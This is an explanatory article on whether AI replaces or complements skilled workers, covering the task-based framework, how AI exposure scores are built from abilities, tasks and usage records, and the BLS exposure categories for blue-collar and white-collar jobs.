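# Whether AI replaces or complements skilled workers, and which blue-collar and white-collar jobs are most exposed

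## Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will replace skilled workers, so that employers want fewer of them, or complement them, making them more valuable to employers. Much of the public argument divides workers into blue-collar, who do physical work in the trades, in factories and on building sites, and white-collar, who handle information, mostly at desks. This division is little help in judging how exposed a particular job is. For most of the twentieth century, people expected machines to threaten blue-collar jobs first. Since chatbots became good at writing, many have expected them to threaten white-collar jobs first.

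Plumbers, electricians, cabinet makers and graphic designers are all skilled workers, meaning that their jobs take long training, whether through an apprenticeship or a degree. The first three are blue-collar and the graphic designer is white-collar. A plumber works in buildings that other people built and altered, looking for a leak behind a wall that may not match any drawing. An electrician doing repairs works in similar conditions, but one wiring a new block of flats works from plans. A cabinet maker has comparable hand skills but works mostly in a workshop, where the benches stay put, the boards arrive flat and a computer-controlled cutter can shape many of the parts. A graphic designer delivers image files, which an AI model can also produce from a written description, although somebody still has to find out what the client wants. All four write quotes and chase invoices, and AI can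 help with those tasks.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Economists deal with this variety by treating an occupation, a named kind of job such as electrician, as a bundle of tasks. A task is a single piece of work within a job, such as preparing a quote or soldering a joint. In *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, Autor and Price (2013) define a task as an activity that produces some output and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to that activity. The distinction matters because economists had long measured the skill a job demands by the average schooling of the people who do it. That measure ranks an electrician with several years of apprenticeship below a graduate who copies figures between spreadsheets, and it doesn't show which of them a machine could replace.

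The usual list of tasks for US jobs is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of about 900 occupations. The department revises it as work changes. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, count twelve quarterly updates since 2023 that re-rated, dropped or added tasks. O\*NET reflects American workplaces and has no separate entry for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labour AI systems depend on.

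From such a list, researchers can estimate an occupation's exposure, the share of its work that AI could do or greatly speed up. They use several formulas, but under any of them, an exposure of 60 percent does not mean that 60 percent of the workers will lose their jobs, or that each worker has a 60 percent chance of losing theirs. Lund and colleagues describe exposure scores as "signals, not forecasts", and object that analysts often forget the limits that the scores' creators spelled out.

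A task is exposed if AI can help with it, whether by automating or augmenting it. Automation means a machine or AI system does the task in place of a person, while augmentation means a person still does the task but AI makes them faster or better at it. A technology replaces a group of workers if it lowers demand for them, and complements them if it raises demand for them or their value. The spreadsheet did some of each. It took over the arithmetic that filled much of a bookkeeper's day, and it let financial analysts run calculations that were impractical on paper. Automating a task can make the person who used to do it more valuable if enough other work remains that only that person can do, as with builders who use power tools.

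A list of tasks does not capture everything in a job. A plumber's list can include replacing a valve and talking to the customer but leave out judging that the valve is not the problem. Lund and colleagues say such lists miss knowledge that workers cannot put into words, relationships and trust, and the way one piece of work leads into the next. Eloundou and colleagues, who built the most widely cited exposure scores in 2023, conceded that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Researchers still use the method, mostly because a job is too varied to rate as a whole.

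### What computers took over

The task approach began as an attempt to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. Economists called this pattern "skill-biased technical change", a name that describes it without explaining it. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for the cause in what computers do. They compared computers to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to instructions on punched cards. They argued that a modern computer, like the loom, works on symbols and follows stored instructions that specify in advance what to do in every contingency.

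They therefore define a routine task as one that follows rules explicit enough for someone to program. Driving across town bores most adults, but in 2003 it counted as non-routine because nobody could write down the rules. Reading handwriting on a cheque was non-routine for the same reason. Both blue-collar and white-collar jobs included routine tasks, such as fitting a windscreen on an assembly line and much of the daily work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Nineteenth-century office technology had created a huge demand for clerks to process information, whereas computers could do that processing themselves.

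Classifying tasks as routine or non-routine, and as manual or cognitive, gives a grid of four cells. Autor and colleagues predicted the effects below for computers, well before the current kind of AI.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Assembly-line worker. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Janitor or truck driver. Computers do little either way. |
| **Cognitive** | Bank teller or record-keeping clerk. Computers replace workers on a large scale. | Lawyer, doctor or manager. Computers strongly complement workers. |

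On this grid, graphic designers belong with lawyers, who have little to fear from computers and much to gain. Plumbers and electricians who do repair work belong with janitors and truck drivers. Cabinet makers are harder to place, because fitting a cupboard into the crooked corner of an old house is non-routine, while cutting forty identical doors is close to repetitive assembly. Autor and colleagues allowed for such cases in a footnote, citing a 1960 argument by Herbert Simon, an early theorist of AI, that control over the surroundings can substitute for flexibility. A machine that cannot adapt can still do a job that seems to need adapting if someone first arranges the surroundings so that nothing varies. A machine also doesn't have to copy everything the worker did. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to check a signature or make small talk.

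The complementing half of the argument needs more explaining than the replacing half. Autor and colleagues assumed that production needs both routine and non-routine tasks, and that neither is a good stand-in for the other. A lawyer argues better after an exhaustive search of the records, and a manager decides better with up-to-date market figures, so when searches and figures become cheap an hour of the lawyer's or manager's time produces more. They wrote this as a formula:

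*Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β

Here *Q* is output, *R* is routine labour, *C* is computing, *N* is non-routine labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of non-routine work. Routine labour and computing are in the same bracket, so one can perfectly replace the other, and the wage for routine work falls in step with the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies the bracket, so its wage rises as the bracket grows. If β is one half, for example, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine one. Workers then move towards non-routine work, depending on their relative skill at each kind. Perfect substitution is a simplification, and the argument requires only that computers substitute more easily for routine work than for non-routine work. The formula also leaves out janitors and truck drivers, since computers seemed to affect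 them little.

To test the idea, Autor and colleagues combined task ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the forerunner of O\*NET, with census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task the work involved, on a scale where the 1960 average was 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 62 for non-routine interactive tasks, such as managing and persuading, and to 59 for non-routine analytic tasks. The average for routine cognitive tasks had fallen to 44, and almost all of that drop came after 1980. The average for routine manual tasks rose until about 1980, then fell back to 49. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, where they had been small in the 1960s, before computers spread.

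This is a correlation, as Autor and colleagues acknowledged. The ideal experiment would need two identical, closed economies, only one of which got cheap computers. Over the same years, the share of graduates and women in the workforce was also growing, and either change alone could have altered the mix of tasks. But the same shifts occurred within education groups and within each sex, which makes those explanations much weaker. Autor and colleagues estimated that their model accounts for 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes in the work done within occupations that kept the same names.

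The result for non-routine manual tasks fits the grid less neatly. They fell from 50 to 41, even though computers were expected to have little effect on them. The steepest decline came in the 1960s, too early for computers to be a likely cause, so work that a technology cannot do may still shrink for other reasons.

### Why some tasks resisted the machine

Programmers struggled to automate non-routine work because the people who did it could not explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi put the general point in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." People do not learn to drive from the theory of the motor car, and most could not list the features by which they recognise a friend. A hotel cleaner who finds a drinks can on the floor throws it away, but puts a bottle of perfume found there back on the shelf, without consulting a rule. Economists call this kind of knowledge tacit. It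 stayed with people because a conventional program has to specify every step. This protected cleaners as much as lawyers, but lawyers benefited far more because they could also use cheap computer searches.

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for something like a billion years, while abstract thought, "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard to people because it is new. On this account, it is harder to build a machine that can get under a sink and feel for a loose nut than one that can add up the plumber's bill.

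AI researchers often treat Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people tend to be easy for machines and vice versa, as a law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested it and that the pattern comes from the choice of examples. Researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. With those left out, the remaining tasks are bound to fit the pattern. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012 or 2013, when deep learning suddenly made machines good at recognising objects. Narayanan warns that the same could happen in robotics, so telling manual workers that their evolved skills will protect them is false comfort. That warning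 seems right, but Moravec's observation has held up rather better as a description of the order in which machines have learned tasks so far, which is why people who study the trades still rely on it.

With AI, nobody has to write the rules. A model trained on enough examples of handwriting can read the scrawled cheque, even though not even its engineers can state the rules it follows. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, brought the same method to drafting, summarising, programming and giving advice. By late 2026 companies were running these models as agents, programs that use software tools to work through a job of many steps without a person directing each one. Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of office work. AI has thus advanced fastest in the cell of the grid where computers complemented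 people. The OECD policy brief *AI and Employment* reports that the occupations most exposed to AI have tended to be high-skilled, white-collar ones, including managers, engineers and lawyers. Progress in physical work has been less even. Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic as an example of a task no programmer could specify, but driverless cars, which Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago, now carry passengers through it. Streets have lanes and signs, however, and a company can map them beforehand, whereas robots still lag badly in places nobody has prepared for them, such as the cupboard under a stranger's sink.

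## How exposure scores are calculated

Researchers estimate how much of an occupation AI could do from one of three kinds of evidence: the abilities the job needs, the tasks on its O\*NET list, or records of what people ask AI systems to do. Scores based on abilities or tasks measure theoretical exposure (what AI should be able to do), while scores based on usage records measure observed exposure (what people already use it for). Every method also requires judgment calls, such as how to count a task that AI could speed up only with software that doesn't exist yet. These choices can move tens of millions of American workers into or out of the exposed group.

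### Scores built from abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the best-known ability-based scores in 2021. O\*NET rates occupations on 52 abilities, among them written comprehension, manual dexterity and stamina. Felten and colleagues took ten things that AI systems had been getting better at, such as recognising images, translating and reading, and had crowd workers judge how closely each one related to each ability. Adding up the answers gave every ability an exposure value. They then averaged those values for each occupation, counting an ability for more if it is important to the job and if the job needs a high level of it:

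*occupation score* = Σ (*ability exposure* × *importance* × *level*) / Σ (*importance* × *level*)

Here Σ means "add up over all the abilities". Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.8 and manual dexterity with an exposure of 0.2. If comprehension has three times the weight of dexterity in a job, the job scores 0.65. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.35.

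The method covers more than chatbots, because the ten applications include image recognition and speech as well as text, and it doesn't require anyone to judge thousands of separate tasks. Its weakness is that it is based on the abilities a job requires rather than the work itself. A cabinet maker needs much the same dexterity to fit a cupboard in a crooked corner as to assemble forty identical ones, so the score does not reflect the difference between the two kinds of work.

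The scores also have no natural unit, so researchers usually report how far an occupation's score is from the average. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study relating AI exposure to working conditions, puts ability-based and task-based scores on a common scale this way, but cautions that this does not mean they cover the same technology.

### Scores built from tasks

Most current research starts from tasks and usually uses the ratings in *GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The paper covers 19,265 tasks from 1,016 O\*NET occupations. For each task, raters judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time a person needs by at least half with no loss of quality. Equal quality meant that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters imagined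 a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could read and write text, take in up to 2,000 words at a time and know nothing about the past year. They put each task in one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Examples from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No exposure. The model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality. | Cleaning or repairing products that failed an inspection |
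| E1 | Direct exposure. A chatbot alone halves the time. | Translating a text, summarising a medium-length document |
| E2 | Exposure with extra software. A chatbot alone is not enough, but software built on it could halve the time. | Searching an organisation's own records, negotiating a purchase |
| E3 | Exposure with image tools. A system that can view and create images is what makes the difference. | Reading scanned pages, editing a picture to instructions |

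The E2 class is broad because raters could use it whenever they could easily imagine suitable software, even if no one was building it. Negotiating a contract qualified because each side could write down its position and have a model resolve the differences, although, according to the instructions, many people would first have to agree to work that way. Prescribing allergy medicine also qualified, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision.

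The 50 percent threshold also hides differences in how much time AI saves. A task that AI makes 40 percent faster doesn't count as exposed, while one that takes a twentieth of the time counts the same as one that takes half. Eloundou and colleagues called the threshold "somewhat arbitrary" but defended it as easy for raters to apply. They also expected real savings to be smaller than the raters guessed, and a high threshold allows for that.

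The human raters were the authors, who rated the plainly physical activities, and contractors who had earlier reviewed the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated every task separately. Few of the contractors had first-hand knowledge of the occupations, and they mostly rated general activities without seeing which occupation each belonged to. O\*NET puts a casino cashier cashing cheques at a window and an online merchant emailing order confirmations under the same activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", although a chatbot can be of much help only to the merchant.

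Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about 81 percent of tasks when asked only whether a chatbot alone was enough. That is not far above chance, since each answered yes for only about one task in seven, and two raters who did so at random would agree on roughly 75 percent. The correlation between their answers was 0.22, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.59 when E2 tasks counted for half. The two sets of occupation scores agree much better than the ratings of single tasks, because averaging over all the tasks in an occupation removes some of the noise.

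### From task ratings to an occupation score

To turn the classes into a number, researchers give each E1 task a score of 1 and each E0 task a score of 0. Tasks in E2 get a weight between 0 and 1, usually written as the Greek letter delta (δ), and so do tasks in E3, which Eloundou and colleagues merged with E2 in all their analyses. The occupation's score is the sum of its task scores, each multiplied by the share of working time that the task takes:

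*occupation score* = Σ (*share of time on the task* × *task score*)

A hypothetical office manager at a small plumbing firm spends 40 percent of the week on letters and quotes, which are E1 tasks. Matching invoices to jobs in the firm's accounts system takes another 30 percent and is E2. Receiving deliveries and handing out tools takes the last 30 percent and is E0.

| Delta | Calculation | Score |
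|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.30 × 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 | 0.70 |

Every row describes the same manager's week. Researchers often count an occupation as exposed when its score is above 0.5, and this job meets that threshold when delta is more than one third. Eloundou and colleagues published all three versions of their scores as alpha, beta and zeta. Most later studies use beta, which sets delta to 0.5.

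O\*NET does not record how many hours people spend on each task, so researchers have to approximate the working time in the formula. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET marks as core to the occupation twice the weight of supplemental ones. They acknowledged that ignoring how important each task is led to curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Other researchers have asked a language model to estimate the hours, or estimated them from O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

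The difference can be large. If O\*NET split the office manager's job into two E1 tasks, three E2 tasks and five small E0 tasks, counting every task equally would give a score of 0.35 at a delta of 0.5, instead of 0.55.

### Why no data can settle delta

Delta sets how much a time saving that nobody can make yet should count today. Timing office managers before and after their firms install AI software for the accounts would not measure it. Raters put a task in E2 only if they believe that suitable software would halve the time, so the experiment would test whether the label was right. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) conclude in *Who Counts as Exposed?* that the weight is a judgement about the purpose of the score, and that more evidence about AI cannot replace this judgement.

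A firm deciding which staff to train next spring has good reason to set delta near zero, while a ministry planning courses for people who will retire in the 2060s has good reason to set it near one. Eloundou and colleagues chose 0.5 to allow for the extra investment that such software needs. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't make 0.5 more correct than a value such as one third.

A researcher could count how many of the tasks that raters put in E2 in 2023 had working software three years later. This would show how often potential turns into practice, which would be useful for forecasting. The researcher would still have to choose how many years ahead the score should cover, and that choice would play the same role as delta.

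Delta, the weight given to extra software and image tools, has a large effect on the results. By the human ratings, 3 percent of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if only a chatbot counts, and 49 percent do if the extra tools count in full. The widely quoted figure of 19 percent comes from giving those tools half credit.

Mouchel and colleagues made the same comparison with new ratings. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, rate 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task using instructions rewritten for 2026. They told the models to break each task into steps and label the task by the step that takes up most of the time. They also gave the models news reports, research abstracts and O\*NET survey answers about the job. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

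| Delta | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings | Mouchel and colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Either set of ratings can come out higher, depending on delta. The newer count is less sensitive to delta because the seven models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in E2 or E3, against 41 percent in GPT-4's 2023 ratings, and most of them rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did. This is probably partly because the technology changed. The 2026 instructions describe an agent that can browse websites, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own login, which would have needed extra software in 2023. The models were also much less likely than GPT-4 to give credit for software that does not exist.

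### Scores built from records of use

Records of use avoid some of this guesswork. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts samples of its users' conversations by O\*NET task. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined those records with the 2023 ratings to calculate observed exposure. They first give each task a coverage score:

*coverage* = *U* × *F* × *A*

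*U* is a usage threshold. It equals 1 if the records contain at least 100 work-related uses of Claude for the task, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, and 0 otherwise. *F* is a feasibility filter, which equals 1 if the task's score under the 2023 ratings is at least 0.5, so that E1 and E2 tasks both pass, and 0 otherwise. *A* is an automation weight between 0.5 and 1:

*A* = ½ + ½ × (*C* × *s* + *P*) / (*C* + *P*)

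Here *C* is the number of work conversations about the task in the Claude app, and *s* is the share of them in which Claude did the task rather than helping a person do it. *P* is the number of uses through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The formula counts all of these uses as fully automated. A task gets a weight of 0.5 if Claude only helped people do it, and 1 if every use was automated. The occupation's observed exposure is the average of its tasks' coverage scores, weighted by an estimate of the time each task takes.

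For the plumbing firm's office manager, suppose the records show 600 conversations about letters and quotes, with Claude doing the task in a third of them, and another 200 uses through the programming interface. The automation weight is then ½ + ½ × (200 + 200) / 800, or 0.75. If invoice matching has only 60 uses, it falls below the threshold and its coverage is 0. The job's observed exposure is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30, compared with a theoretical exposure of 0.55 at a delta of 0.5. Forty more conversations about invoices, all of them augmenting, would raise observed exposure to 0.45, so a small change in use near the threshold can change the score substantially.

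Real occupations show the same gap between theory and use. The 2023 ratings put theoretical exposure in computing and mathematical occupations at 94 percent, but Massenkoff and McCrory found observed exposure of 33 percent. The 2023 raters considered authorising drug refills and passing the prescription to a pharmacy fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not find this task in Claude's records. They suggest that legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all limit use.

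Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with no coverage. Their tasks appeared too rarely to pass the threshold, but some of these workers may still use AI.

Observed exposure also depends more on the theoretical scores than its name implies. The feasibility filter gives no coverage to a task that the 2023 ratings put in E0, however often people use Claude for it, and about 3 percent of the recorded use was for such tasks. For that reason, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* does not treat such hybrid scores as independent evidence of adoption.

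The records also come from one company, so Claude's traffic doesn't include lawyers' use of a specialist legal service or designers' use of another firm's image generator. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that each step involved a judgement, including how much more to count an automated use than an augmenting one. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed.

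In *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sampled about 100,000 US conversations with the company's free Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024, and another 100,000 in which users had clicked a thumbs up or thumbs down. They matched the conversations to 332 work activities that O\*NET records across many occupations, rather than to tasks specific to one occupation.

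A language model labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the chatbot did. Someone who asks how to bleed a radiator, for example, is trying to do a physical job, while the chatbot is explaining how to do it. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of labels had nothing in common. Tomlinson and colleagues found that in installation and repair, AI is more likely to assist people than to perform the work.

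Their applicability score for an occupation is a sum over its activities:

*applicability* = Σ (*used* × *completion* × *scope* × *weight*)

*Used* is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of the recorded activity, and 0 otherwise. *Completion* is the share of the activity's conversations in which the chatbot finished what the user wanted. *Scope* is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and *weight* is the activity's importance to the occupation. If *used* is 1, an activity with a completion rate of 0.8, a scope of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the score. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate the sum once for users' goals and once for the chatbot's actions, then average the two. They leave physical work out of the second sum because a text chatbot cannot do it.

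The 0.05 percent threshold was chosen to minimize the number of occupations with all or none of their activities covered. This spreads the occupations out for comparison, but a score of 0.3 does not mean that AI can do 30 percent of the job. According to the paper, "relative comparisons are more meaningful than absolute scores".

The conversations come from a free consumer product, so a teenager's request for help with a letter is recorded as letter-writing and can count towards a secretary's score. A yes-or-no threshold limits this effect, because heavy use of an activity counts no more than modest use. The records end in September 2024, before agents were common, so the scores very likely understate what people use AI for now. Use broadened even during the nine months covered. At the start, 20 activities made up three quarters of what users were trying to do, and by the end it took 28.

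### How far the scores agree

Exposure scores sometimes depend heavily on who does the rating, which suggests that exposure is not a stable property of a job. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the exact instructions from the 2023 study to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. The highest average exposure score among the three models was 3.6 times the lowest. Yin and colleagues concluded that research on AI and jobs relies on a measure produced by the same technology it is meant to evaluate.

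Other tests with several models found much less disagreement. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by how well AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and feedback. It compares three 2026 models given the same instructions. Their average occupation scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and the correlations between the models ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used disagreed by an intermediate amount, with average task scores from 0.21 to 0.37, the highest about 1.8 times the lowest.

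The instructions may explain much of the difference. Eloundou and colleagues adjusted the wording of their instructions until GPT-4's answers matched a sample of human ones, and they warned that small changes in wording altered the results. Yin and colleagues suspect that these instructions fit GPT-4 in particular. Later models may also rate tasks as if the text-only system of early 2023 were far more capable than it was. This explanation is a guess, because the studies differed in both models and instructions, but it suggests that the 3.6-fold spread is close to a worst case.

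In Yin and colleagues' results, models agreed on purely physical and purely linguistic work and differed most on supervisors and on occupations that mix physical and mental tasks. In the 2023 ratings, human raters and GPT-4 also agreed closely on the trades. They gave occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship average scores of 0.04 and 0.06 respectively, and neither found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including plumbers' helpers.

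For occupations that need a bachelor's degree, the two scores were close at a delta of 0.5 (0.47 and 0.51) but further apart at a delta of 1 (0.70 and 0.84). Graphic designers had the second most variable scores of any occupation.

The measures that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, compiled in February 2026 also differ most near the top of the scale. The Lab combined them into a composite using a statistical method that finds what they have in common. *Artificial Intelligence & Labor* (2026) compares that composite and six of the individual measures with Claude's records for 586 occupations, and notes that such measures capture potential, not adoption.

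Mouchel and colleagues compared occupations' exposure scores under the 2023 ratings with scores under a version of their own ratings adjusted to fit Claude's records. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The occupations whose scores fell the most tend to involve physical work or dealing with people in real time. Nobody has checked the new ratings against the judgement of people who do the jobs, so the 0.21 for court reporters may not be accurate.

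The same seven models also produced very different totals depending on what they were given. Without the news reports, survey answers and step-by-step instructions, 69 million US workers were in occupations with exposure scores above 0.5. With them, the total was 39 million, and it fell to 30 million after the adjustment to Claude's records.

That adjustment gives more weight to models with low ratings. Only 7.6 percent of tasks have any coverage in Claude's records, so the scores are fitted to a target that is mostly zero, and one model that tended to give low ratings ended up with half of the total weight. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the unadjusted version to anyone who wants to describe what AI can do rather than who uses it.

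Lund and colleagues cite Frank and colleagues (2025), who compared a decade of exposure scores and found them weakly related and sometimes contradictory. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, though a combination did better.

Some of this disagreement is expected because older scores measured exposure to other technologies. Eloundou and colleagues found that, with other measures held constant, their scores fell as exposure to robots rose, which makes sense because language models cannot do physical work. A warehouse job can rank high for exposure to robots and low for exposure to chatbots without either score being wrong. Scores for language models agree much more closely. The correlation is 0.73 between the Microsoft scores and the 2023 ratings, and 0.85 between the 2023 ratings and Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted version of them.

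### What the scores leave out

Tasks that need **image generation**, such as producing an illustration to order, usually count for half in the task-based scores because Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 with E2. Their instructions also assumed an image system that could not handle video or read exact measurements from a picture. The usage records are no better, since Copilot in 2024 did worst at creating images and analysing data, and image tools have improved greatly since then. A low score on any of these measures is therefore weak evidence about graphic design's exposure.

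Exposure scores leave out robots almost entirely. The task-based instructions put a task in E0 if more than half of it needs hands or physical presence, which is reasonable for measuring exposure to a chatbot. A plumber's low score therefore reflects the limits of software, and it would stay the same if someone began selling a machine that could replace a valve. Mouchel and colleagues add that the news and research they supplied to their models describe office work far more fully than physical work, so they read a low score for physical work as a lack of documented uses, not as evidence that the job is safe.

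Raters cannot supply the tacit skill that task lists leave out. Someone who has never repaired a boiler can judge the task only from its description in O\*NET. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that good ratings would need people who do the work, or at least know it in depth. Humans and GPT-4 also tended to struggle to rate tasks with frequent in-person contact, such as counselling, where custom or regulation calls for a person.

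Finally, a weighted sum treats tasks as if they were independent. In practice, one task often has to come before the next, so speeding up the second does little if the first still takes all morning. The sum also doesn't show whether the exposed 55 percent of a job is the part customers pay for. AI may therefore affect two jobs with the same score quite differently. Economists have since built an index that adjusts for how far AI complements each job, but the standard scores don't include this adjustment.

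### Using the scores as a rough ranking

Defenders of the scores reply that a measure can be wrong about how exposed jobs are and still rank them sensibly. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, takes a moderate version of this view. It calls the scores valuable approximations for research but urges care when policymakers and the media rely on them. A good deal of evidence supports the defenders. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted scores for 923 occupations were on average almost a third lower than the 2023 ratings, but the correlation between the two rankings was 0.91. *AI and Jobs* (2025), by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy organisation, repeated its labour-market analyses with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar findings each time.

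The ranking does depend on delta, however. When only direct exposure is counted, the correlation between those two rankings drops from 0.92 to 0.54. The ranking is also less reliable for comparing tasks that the 2023 ratings all call feasible. Mouchel and colleagues tested whether the higher-rated of these tasks were more likely to be ones people actually used Claude for. The 2023 ratings put a used task above an unused one 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance and 64 to 67 percent for Mouchel and colleagues' own scores.

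Much of the apparent success of the 2023 ratings thus comes from separating work that a chatbot can help with from work that it cannot. The ratings can place an accountant above a roofer with some confidence, but they are not precise enough to separate an accountant from a paralegal, or to justify giving one of them a place on a retraining scheme because one job scores 0.52 and the other 0.48.

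## Which jobs are most exposed, and why collar colour does not predict it

Web developers, customer service representatives and personal financial advisers are among the workers most exposed to AI, while firefighters, dental hygienists, housekeeping cleaners, carpenters and roofers are among the least. These classifications come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which sorted 831 occupations into four exposure categories in August 2026.

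Collar colour is a fair first guess at how exposed a job is to chatbots, since desk jobs are generally the most exposed and hands-on jobs the least. It fails for robots and machine tools, and desk jobs also differ widely in their exposure. Some workers fit neither collar. A dental hygienist, for example, has a college qualification but spends the day with patients, using small sharp tools.

### The four official categories

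In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, BLS combined five existing sets of scores, without testing any AI system or surveying any workers. Three are theoretical: the ability-based scores by Felten and colleagues, the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and a set by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, rate tasks under Eloundou and colleagues' scheme. The other two come from usage records, one for Anthropic's Claude and one for Microsoft's Copilot.

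The five sets of scores use different units, so BLS converted each score into a percentile rank. A rank of 0.70 means that 70 percent of occupations scored strictly lower. Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their scores, which differ in who did the rating and in how much credit extra software gets. BLS ranked the occupations on all six and took the median rank, so it did not have to choose a delta.

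For each occupation, BLS then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks, which is the midpoint between them. A job with theoretical ranks of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.85 and usage ranks of 0.40 and 0.60 would score 0.80 for theory and 0.50 for use. BLS used a clustering algorithm to divide the 831 occupations into four groups with similar pairs of scores. No fixed score therefore separates "high" from "very high", and two jobs on either side of a boundary may be almost alike.

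About a quarter of the occupations (206) were in the top category, according to the news site TechInformed. The table gives examples from each category. Those for "low" and "very high" come partly from *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

| BLS category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Very high | Web developers, customer service representatives, personal financial advisers |
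| High | Construction managers, construction and building inspectors |
| Moderate | Solar panel installers |
| Low | Firefighters, dental hygienists, housekeeping cleaners, carpenters, roofers, construction labourers |

The construction examples come from *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade body. It puts 45 of 47 construction occupations in the low or moderate categories and none in the highest. The two exceptions are managers and inspectors, whose work NAHB describes as more planning, scheduling, documents and compliance than hands-on building. A construction manager is two categories above a roofer, though both may work on the same site. Plumbers and electricians, as construction workers, must also fall in one of the lower two categories. The evidence for plumbers is unusually firm.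 Nordqvist reports strong agreement among the seven measures compared by the Yale Budget Lab that plumbers had minimal exposure.

Three of the five sources rely on the same judgements about what AI can do, because Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed the 2023 scheme and the Claude measure uses the 2023 ratings as a filter, so the five are not fully independent. BLS also had no score for 211 of the 4,155 combinations of occupation and source, which affected 75 occupations. It predicted the missing scores from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

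The age of the evidence is a bigger problem. The theoretical scores describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, before agents could operate office software. Most of the sources also leave out image and video generation, which again makes them a poor guide to graphic design. The categories rank occupations relative to one another, so they would not change if AI became twice as useful in every occupation.

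BLS cautions that exposure is not a forecast and that a low category doesn't make a job safe from technological change. The categories also don't separate automation from augmentation. For example, the top group includes both the web developer whose software writes its own tests and the customer service representative whose callers now talk to a machine.

### How the cabinet maker and the designer changed places

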